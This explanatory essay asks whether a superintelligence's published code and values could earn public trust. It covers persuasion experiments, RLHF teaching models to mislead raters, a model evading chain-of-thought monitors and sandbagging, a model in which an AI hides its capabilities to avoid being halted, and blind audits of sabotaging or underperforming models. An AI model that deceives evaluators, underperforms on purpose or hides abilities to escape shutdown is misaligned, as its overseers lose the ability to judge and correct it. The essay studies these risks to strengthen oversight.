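*Against Coercion* (2026) opens with a thought experiment in which an intelligent being wakes up to find that its designers will destroy it unless it adopts their values. The expected reaction is mistrust rather than wholehearted agreement. Any system, including a superintelligence, that expects people to shut down whatever they distrust has the same reason to publish something reassuring whether or not it means what it says.

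In the Bayes formula, dT therefore equals dU. If evaluators never accuse a sound system and have a 1 in 100 chance of exposing a faulty one, a release that draws no complaint raises the probability that the system is sound from 10% to 10.1%, from 50% to 50.3%, or from 90% to 90.1%, depending on the prior.

The evaluators' silence could even be slight evidence against the system. People who can't follow code may raise false alarms about it, and an honest system might leave in harmless code that looks sinister, while a dishonest one would have removed it. If evaluators accuse 3% of sound systems and 1% of faulty ones, their silence lowers a 50% prior that the system is sound to 49.5%.

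A perfectly reassuring statement could be a bad sign for a similar reason. An honest system can publish one only if the truth is perfectly reassuring. Suppose the truth is perfectly reassuring for 60% of honest systems, while every dishonest system publishes a perfect statement. Reading a perfect statement should then lower a reader's confidence that the system is honest from 50% to about 38%. But a dishonest superintelligence could work this out and add a few modest admissions, so a statement with admissions would soon be no more informative than one without.

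### Persuasion ahead of assessment

A superintelligence could also argue its case in conversation, and AI systems are already better at this than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

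| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. Coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

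The AI's lead seems to have come from volume. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered in under a second, while debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

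Listeners mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also linked as strongly as true ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that AI can talk people into false beliefs as well.

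In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for it. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI increased the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the AI was arguing about policy rather than asking for trust in itself. The experiments therefore show that people can be persuaded by claims they can't assess, but not that an AI could talk people into trusting it.

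Training may make this worse without anyone intending it. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the developers adjust the first model to get high ratings from the second. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. They paid 35 experienced readers and 10 computing students to judge the answers and programs within a few minutes.

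After the models were trained, evaluators approved their output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the output was correct hardly more often. In one version of the reading task, evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers before the training and 35% afterwards. For programs, the rate fell from 70% to 52%.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code had cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable, and that the model standing in for human raters was never given the passages. When they fixed these faults in one version of the experiment and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human evaluations, and they accept that training a model on people's approval gives it an incentive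 to mislead them.

The faulty set-up may still be informative about disclosure. The raters' stand-in lacked the facts to settle the question, so it could reward an answer only for sounding right. Readers of a superintelligence's statement of values would be in much the same position. In a separate test, *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that this kind of training raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%. In a test set about marketplaces, the training also increased empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

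### What companies publish about their models' values

AI companies already publish documents about how their models should behave. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares the constitution Anthropic released for its Claude models in 2023 with the one that has since replaced it. The first gave short, precise instructions for choosing between possible answers, drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The current one, written mainly by the philosopher Amanda Askell, addresses Claude directly and favours broad values and good judgement over rigid rules. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a public framework for model behaviour.

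*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues for publishing such principles. The alternative is to train a model on the choices of many hired raters, which outsiders can't see. Written principles are easier for the public to understand and debate, and they give society more influence over the tools that companies use on it. The paper cites a 2023 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on principles gathered from members of the public performed as well as the company's own version or better.

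This is a good argument about debate but a weaker one about confidence. A constitution states what a company wants its model to value, and training may not produce those values. But millions of people use these models, and anyone who catches one lying can point to the passage that forbids it. The document therefore helps people detect faults in ordinary use, but not conduct that would appear only in rare situations or only once a system had more power. The move from rules to judgement may also make breaches harder to identify, since people can disagree about whether an answer showed good judgement.

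Researchers don't appear to have measured whether either company's document changed public confidence. Each company also wrote about a system that other people could test, whereas the superintelligence in the opening case writes about itself, and no one can test it.

### When the reasoning gets harder to read

Evaluators can currently learn something about a model from its chain of thought, though the text may omit what determined the answer. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes avoided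 detection while carrying out sabotage. OpenAI's more detailed safety document, as quoted by Gizmodo, called the drop in monitorability a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI added that the evidence came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors, and that it had seen no sign of messages hidden in ordinary text. It also judged Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

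The number of flags depends on how often a model misbehaves and how often the monitors detect it. If they detected only half as much of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. OpenAI had other evidence that Astra's conduct had improved, so this may not be why Astra was flagged less. But as models become harder to monitor, a clean record justifies less confidence.

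Some safety experts worried more about the precedent. Fortune (2026) reported their fear that other companies would copy and extend looped Transformers, an architectural feature of Astra, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to help set an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. If the experts' fear comes true, evaluators will have lost one of their best sources of evidence before a superintelligence publishes anything.

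OpenAI's announcement contrasts with the opening case. It gave readers a reason to be less confident in the company's ability to oversee its model, and Gizmodo told its readers that the safety document was not reassuring. A company that cared only about reassuring people would have left this out, so the admission is better evidence of candour than a statement of good intentions.

### Would the public be reassured?

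A superintelligence would probably win people over whether or not anyone could evaluate it. It could answer each person's questions about a file they couldn't read, patiently and fluently, for as long as they liked. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders was largest with people who initially disagreed, although they also had more room to change their views. Of those people, 48% ended up supporting the position after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

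Experts might endorse the system without having evaluated its code. A biologist who had solved a hard problem with its help would have seen its competence first-hand, and might vouch for its honesty too. Its developers could also be misled, as Wen and colleagues point out. And many people would want to believe in it. If it was running hospitals or had found a treatment for someone's child, people would be very reluctant to think it might be dangerous.

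The public, however, starts out suspicious. Besides the polls, an analysis of Reddit discussions, *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025), found that the general public leaned towards distrust of generative AI, while software developers and business leaders leaned towards trust. Persuasion also faded in the follow-up survey, though nobody has tested whether repeated conversations would sustain it.

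Competing companies and hostile governments could have their own AI systems argue the opposite case just as fluently. If those systems were equally persuasive, the two sides might roughly cancel out. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever controls the best systems can decide which positions they argue for. A public with one dominant AI system, or several that had agreed not to criticise one another, might hear only one side.

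Publishing the files alone would likely split the public along existing lines. A superintelligence that also argued its own case would probably win over many doubters, at least while it kept talking to them. A shift of a few points in public opinion might be enough to defeat a bill to suspend it.

Neither response would depend on whether the system was trustworthy. People who distrusted every AI would distrust an honest superintelligence just as they would one that planned to take over the power grid.

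### How it could make itself believed

Writers on agreements between people and advanced AI have asked what would make an AI's word credible. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from a theory that wars can happen even when both sides would do better with a settlement, because they disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep to the terms. He thinks both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI. People find AI capabilities hard to measure and AI systems hard to interpret, and an AI whose power is growing can't easily make a credible promise to respect today's terms once it is stronger.

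Goldstein suggests measuring AI capabilities better, capping their growth, designing AI systems that analyse information much as people do, and letting them take part in democratic institutions. He confines the argument to AI with roughly human-level power, because a vastly stronger system would need to bargain with people no more than people need to bargain with ants. His proposals could still affect what happens before AI becomes that powerful.

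Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib have also proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts, so that people and AI systems would both gain from continued trade. Mohseni reports that they leave out the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. He argues that such rights support cooperation only while trade is worth more to the AI than breaking the agreement.

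Mohseni also shows why an AI might be unwilling to disclose its abilities honestly. Suppose people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, and that such systems are not too common. Let V be what the AI gains if it is allowed to continue, and η the chance that a test would expose its concealment. Hiding its ability is then worthwhile if it costs less than

(1 − η) × V

If V is 100 and η is 0.1, an AI will hide its ability whenever the cost of hiding it is below 90. If η is 0.95, it will do so only when the cost is below 5. When the cost is below the threshold, highly capable systems hide their ability whether their values are good or bad. A system's claim to have only modest abilities would then be no evidence about its abilities or its values.

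A much stronger party can sometimes reassure a weaker one by giving something up. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use a decisive advantage in AI to crush them. The United States could send costly signals or offer foreclosure guarantees, which are steps that would make crushing them difficult or impossible. A superintelligence might similarly hand over control of its data centres or give up the ability to copy itself. An untrustworthy system would be less willing to do either, so these acts would be better evidence of trustworthiness than publishing code. But evaluators would have to confirm that it had kept no hidden copy, which might be as difficult as evaluating the code.

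AI systems may be able to make some promises that people can't. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that a system could commit itself to erasing private information that someone revealed to it. The same ability could also make an AI's threats more credible, and so help it extort people.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) describes a way to enforce an AI agent's commitments without knowing what it is thinking. Before the agent can take an action that affects a protected system, it must supply a proof that the action respects the contract, and software must check the proof. The guarantee depends on the contract's designers accounting for every relevant change, including changes from outside, and on limiting what else the agent can reach. The public could have warranted confidence, for instance, that a superintelligence would not move money out of a particular account, without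 knowing anything about its values. Mohseni doubts that any such device would hold indefinitely, because the party it binds may later become smart enough to get around the enforcement.

### Should an honest system refuse unearned trust?

Suppose an honest superintelligence predicts that publishing will raise public confidence in its honesty from 50% to 75%, although the evidence supports no change. It could accept the extra trust, which would bring the public closer to the truth and might lead people to accept its help sooner. If it declined, a dishonest rival might gain that trust instead, since people often penalise those who admit something awkward.

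The case for refusing is stronger. An honest adviser doesn't encourage a client to believe something for a bad reason, even when the belief is true. People who learn from an honest superintelligence that publishing unreadable code is enough to earn trust will apply the same standard to the next one, which may not be honest. If half of the systems that publish are trustworthy, a public that trusts them all will trust a faulty one as often as a sound one.

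A superintelligence that refused people's trust could still publish its code, because people may have a right to it and evaluators may improve. It could say plainly that the release is no reason to trust it, and publish its own estimate of how likely evaluators would be to find a serious fault. It could also decline to argue for its own trustworthiness in private conversations.

A dishonest system could copy all of this, and people might find its modesty charming, just as Sah and Feiler's clients could gain trust in an adviser who seemed to be acting against his own interest. So the public shouldn't treat the refusal as evidence of honesty. But if people took the statement literally, their confidence would stay at 50% whichever kind of system had made it. The dishonest system would then gain nothing by copying the honest one, and the honest one would lose only trust that it couldn't have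 earned by publishing.

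## How disclosure could be made to earn confidence

The public can't rely on a superintelligence's own estimate of the detection rate, because a dishonest superintelligence would publish whatever estimate suited it. Someone else would have to make the estimate. Evaluators can measure their own detection rate, inspect the material again when they have better tools, and report what they left unchecked. Disclosers can make promises specific enough for outsiders to notice when one is broken. These measures would make most disclosures more informative, but some stop working when the discloser is far more capable than its evaluators.

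### Planting faults to test the evaluators

The most direct way to measure a detection rate is to hide known faults and count how many the evaluators find. Someone outside the evaluating team copies the material and puts a serious fault in some of the copies. The evaluators then inspect all the copies without knowing which ones were altered.

If the detection rate is e, the chance of finding all of n planted faults is e^n. Evaluators with a rate of 90% would find 30 out of 30 only about 4% of the time, and worse evaluators less often. A team that finds all 30 can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, a rate of about 90% or more. If the team misses one, the result supports a rate of only about 85% or more. To show a rate of 99%, it would have to find about 300 planted faults without a miss.

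The untouched copies are included because a team that flagged everything would also find 30 out of 30. These copies need to be free of defects, which is harder to ensure than it seems. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested AI auditors on work by a different company's model, and some apparent false alarms turned out to be real defects in the supposedly clean items.

Planting faults can also expose a worthless check before anyone relies on it. *CleanScore* (2026) describes a method for detecting when a language model does suspiciously well on the published versions of test questions. Its developers tested the method by planting such an advantage in their own data. With 100 questions, it never detected an advantage of up to 10 percentage points and detected one of 20 points only 4% of the time, so a clean result would have done almost nothing to rule out an advantage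 of 20 points or less.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, which weakens the test. In one of Dong's experiments, a simple program checked whether the numbers in a scientific report matched the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports in which they didn't match, which supports a detection rate of at least 94%. It flagged none of 25 reports in which the same wrong result appeared in both the report and the files. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. Someone who had planted only mismatches would have concluded that the program caught nearly everything. The paper is a preprint by one researcher, so the exact figures may change, but a program that only compares a report with its files can't detect an error that appears in both.

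This problem is manageable for most disclosers. Embezzlers, for example, tend to use methods that other embezzlers have used, so a varied set of planted faults will resemble the real ones. But a superintelligence hiding a fault on purpose could choose a kind that no human tester would think of planting. According to *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), no existing test model reliably uses strategy to evade audits, so testers cannot practise on a realistic substitute either. With a much more capable discloser, a perfect score is therefore not a good reason to believe a clean verdict. A poor score is still a good reason to distrust one, because evaluators who miss planted faults would probably miss better-hidden ones too.

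### Blind audits of language models

Researchers have run tests of this kind on language models since 2025. One group trains a model to have a hidden aim or habit, and another investigates the model without knowing what that aim or habit is. In an early exercise, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated system that rated its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For example, the system gave higher ratings to answers that recommended films. Three of the four human teams found the hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* and found that simple methods that relied on questioning it from outside failed.

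Later exercises varied the investigators and how well the models hid their behaviour. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes having an AI agent investigate Marks's model. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team to pick out models that deliberately did badly on tests of ability, which could make a dangerous model look harmless. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained versions of a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, then ran the company's pre-release audit on them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours among them, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

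| Exercise | Investigators | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | Three teams found the hidden aim |
| Anthropic, same model | AI agent with tools for studying the model and its training data | Solved in 13% of runs, or 42% when many runs were pooled |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | Three or four people, 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
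| Taylor and colleagues, second phase | Same team, 80 more person-hours, allowed to retrain the models | 2 of 5 classified correctly |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent, two hours | 5 of 5 classified correctly |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench* | AI agent that could only chat with the models | Behaviour found in 35.5% of runs |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, *AuditBench* | Same agent with its most useful extra tool | Behaviour found in 58.0% of runs |

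The one perfect result came from a test with only three saboteurs, none of them trained to hide. By the same arithmetic as before, finding three out of three supports a detection rate of at least 37%. Taylor and colleagues trained their underperforming models to escape notice and gave the honest ones odd but harmless habits. In the first phase, the investigators missed one of the two underperforming models and accused all three honest ones. Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from so few models and a single team.

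In one study, deliberate underperformance was easier to remove than to detect. Training on one correct answer restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. Evaluators who can modify the models might therefore do better to give all of them this training than to try to identify which ones are holding back.

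*AuditBench* scored the agent leniently, counting a success if any of up to ten guesses was right. In a real audit, someone would have to follow up all ten, and for a sound model all ten would be false leads. Averaged over all the tools, success ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to audit to 22.2% on the hardest, and tools that helped on the easy models often made the agent worse on the hard ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that planting a behaviour by brief retraining may leave traces that a naturally acquired behaviour would not.

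In these exercises, a model's inner workings are the closest equivalent to published source code, and access to them has had mixed results. Anthropic found that tools for examining the internals and searching the training data were key to solving the Marks exercise, but on *AuditBench*, such tools did worse than the best ways of prompting the model from outside.

An evaluator can also find a fault and then fail to report it. Treutlein and colleagues' AI agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 different starting instructions, and its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage. But its overall report flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence was lost among thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The human auditor caught the other two by reading the worst conversations. An evaluator's summary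 therefore needs testing as much as its search does.

Prasanna and colleagues propose exposing a strong model's hidden habits by training a weaker model on its answers, hoping the weaker one will pick up a habit more readily than the skill of concealing it. They tested part of this idea by training copies of the ordinary model behind *AuditBench* on the answers of 14 of its hidden-habit models. When the researchers told the models to answer direct questions about themselves, the hidden-habit models admitted the habit 22% of the time on average, and the trained copies 65%. An AI auditor that saw three answers identified at least the topic of the habit in 78% of trials with the trained copies and 38% with the hidden-habit models. The gain largely disappeared when the researchers trained a smaller model with a different base, and they think the different base was the reason.

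This approach might work better than an ordinary audit against a very capable discloser, because the evaluators would question a weaker copy instead of the discloser itself. But the copies in the main experiment were no weaker than the originals, which had only learned to deny their habits. A superintelligence that knew about the method might also choose its answers so that the copies learned nothing incriminating.

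### Keeping the record for later inspection

Later evaluators may be able to assess a disclosure that today's evaluators can't, if someone has kept it. Suppose today's evaluators detect 10% of serious faults, and evaluators ten years from now would find half of those that the first group missed. A serious fault would then escape both groups 45% of the time (0.9 × 0.5). With a prior of 50% and no false alarms, a clean result today supports 53% confidence that there is no serious fault, and a second clean result would raise it to 69%. If the later evaluators found half of all serious faults, including every one that the first group would have found, two clean results would support 67% confidence.

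The record has to include the exact version of the system that ran, the data used to train it, logs of what it did and the evaluators' own notes. Someone other than the discloser should hold it. A cryptographic commitment, like the lottery organiser's sealed envelope, could show that nobody had changed the files, but not that they were the right files.

Inspecting old material again can help even without better tools. Dong had an AI auditor read 110 faulty programs. One reading caught 10.7% of them, eight readings caught 30.0%, and twenty readings split among three families of models caught 48.2%. But false alarms also rose, to 16.0% of sound programs after eight readings and 36.0% after twenty. By Bayes' rule, if a program had a 50% prior probability of being sound, the absence of any alarm would raise that to about 55% after either eight or twenty readings. The extra readings become valuable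 only if somebody can check the alarms and dismiss the false ones. If all the false alarms were dismissed, having no alarms left after twenty readings would raise the probability to 66%.

Confidence should stay at 53% until the second inspection, so the public can't use the later figure to justify a decision today. The decision also has to be reversible. If a superintelligence takes charge of the power grid in year two, people may learn what went wrong from an inspection in year ten but be unable to undo it.

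The prospect of a later inspection can deter a dishonest discloser. If the discloser has four times as much to lose as to gain, publishing a faulty system stops being worthwhile at a detection rate of 0.2, and the combined rate here is 0.55. But the discloser will be deterred only if someone will still be able to punish it when the fault is found.

Later inspection holds up better than most measures when the discloser is more capable than its evaluators, because the record stays the same while the evaluators improve. They may eventually understand work that was far beyond them when it was published. This depends on people keeping the power to correct the system in the meantime, and on their getting better tools from somewhere other than the system they want to inspect.

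### Promises that outsiders can test

A discloser can make its statement of values more informative by adding promises that name the conduct, who can observe it and what would count as a violation. If a superintelligence promises never to move money out of a particular account without a person's approval, anyone who watches the account can see a breach, whereas nobody could catch it breaking a promise to value human welfare.

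A kept promise is stronger evidence of trustworthiness when an untrustworthy system would have been more likely to break it. Suppose a trustworthy system always keeps its promises and an untrustworthy one breaks them one time in ten. Someone who initially gives a system a 50% chance of being trustworthy should raise that to 89% after 20 opportunities without a breach. If an untrustworthy system would keep every promise until the stakes were high, the estimate should stay at 50% however long the low-stakes record becomes.

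If people raise the stakes in steps, an untrustworthy system has to pass up larger and larger gains to keep looking trustworthy. Suppose there are 100 trustworthy systems and 100 untrustworthy ones. Twenty of the untrustworthy would cheat if they controlled a million dollars, another 30 would wait until they controlled a billion, and the other 50 would wait until nobody could stop them. If people give every system a million dollars and then a billion, and withdraw any that cheat, 150 systems remain and 100 of them are trustworthy. Confidence in any one of them should then be 67%. No further step could safely expose the last 50, because they would cheat only when it was too late to stop them.

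Companies have started letting outsiders test how their models behave. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two companies tested each other's public models for problems such as flattering users and helping people do harm, then published their results in parallel. A competitor has a reason to look for faults, so its clean verdict would be stronger evidence than a friend's, unless the two had agreed to go easy on each other.

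People outside the industry can usually study a model only by sending it questions. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes comparing a model's answers with those of rival models to detect a slant that its developer has given it. The result depends on which rivals the evaluators choose. They can use the method to confirm a slant they already suspect, but not to list every slant a model has.

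Tests of conduct also fail if the system recognises them. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how hard it was to tell automated audits from real use. Their realism score averaged 4.6% and rose to 32.8% when they gave the auditor materials from real deployments, such as actual codebases. Promises about everyday conduct avoid some of this difficulty because every real occasion counts as a test, so there is no separate test to recognise. Such promises would still be useful with a superintelligence for conduct that people can observe directly, provided people could survive the loss if a promise were broken.

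### Publishing what nobody checked

Evaluators who report no serious fault may have read all the material or very little of it. If they read a fifth of a program, would catch 90% of the faults in that part, and a fault is equally likely to be anywhere, they have an 18% chance of catching a fault in the program. Their clean result then raises a 50% prior that the program has no serious fault to 55%. Someone who heard only that these evaluators catch 90% of faults would raise the same prior to 91%.

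Evaluators could prevent this mistake by publishing which parts they read, how long they spent, how they scored on planted faults, which alarms they couldn't resolve and which kinds of fault they had no test for. They should choose the parts at random and announce them only afterwards, because a discloser who knew the choice in advance could put a fault somewhere else. Laws that require audits could require these details from every developer, so that candid developers didn't look worse than rivals who kept quiet.

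Some AI researchers already publish part of this. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The report's conclusion rested partly on the company's audits of new models. Three months later, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether audits of that kind catch saboteurs, and stated that they had tried only models that made no effort to hide. A reader of both documents can see that a clean audit is decent evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence against concealed sabotage.

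Evaluators know what they did, so they can describe their work honestly however capable the discloser is. They can't list kinds of fault they have never imagined, and describing their work doesn't make them better at finding faults. For a superintelligence's code, they might report that nobody knows what most of the program does, in which case their finding no faults should barely change anyone's confidence.

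### What restaurant grades got right

An account of what evaluators checked helps only if people use it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies that require organisations to publish specific facts, such as the nutritional content of food or the amount of toxic pollution they release. A successful policy starts a cycle in which people act on what they learn and the discloser changes in response. The change also has to be in the intended direction. Shoppers who read labels might switch to biscuits with less sugar but more saturated fat, which would not help their hearts.

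Fung and colleagues found that people use new information when it helps them get what they want, fits the way they already make decisions, and is easy to understand. Their leading example is restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles County. Inspectors had long visited kitchens there, but restaurants didn't have to display the results prominently. In November 1997, a local television news programme showed how dirty some kitchens were, and the next month the county ordered restaurants to post a card graded A, B or C (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Diners already knew what the letters meant, and saw them at the door while deciding where to eat.

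Jin and Leslie report that after hygiene grade cards appeared, restaurants' inspection scores rose, diners paid more attention to hygiene differences, and fewer people went to hospital with food-borne illnesses. They conclude that restaurants became cleaner, because diners switching to better restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop in illness. In New York, according to *What a Difference a Grade Makes*, restaurants with an A earned more than those with a B, and those with a C were more likely to close. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) found that consumers responded to posted hygiene scores, and responded more when the researchers made the information more prominent by adding an alert.

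Information that is hard to use has much less effect. Since 1983, American employers have had to give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals. One study cited by Fung and colleagues found that workers understood only about 60% of the contents, and many who understood them would have found it hard to change jobs or persuade their managers to use different chemicals.

Los Angeles diners relied on restaurant grades, which are only as reliable as the inspectors who give them. The Transparency Policy Project reports that Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, found inflated grades in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. In *Fudging the Nudge*, he recommends that cities publish full inspection records with a code for each inspector. Outsiders could then spot an inspector who gives nearly everyone an A. This would be an inexpensive way to test evaluators without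 planting test cases.

A similar card for a published program could put the evaluators' test score next to their verdict: "Evaluators found no serious fault. In a test, they found 3 of 30 planted faults." Most people could see from this that the verdict meant little. A letter grade alone would be dangerous for a superintelligence, because people would trust an A as they do on a restaurant door, even though the evaluators may not recognize faults as well as a health inspector recognizes a dirty kitchen. Restaurant grades also worked because diners could eat elsewhere and a restaurant that lost customers could clean up. A superintelligence that ran the power grid wouldn't lose customers over a bad grade, so somebody would need to be able to make it respond.
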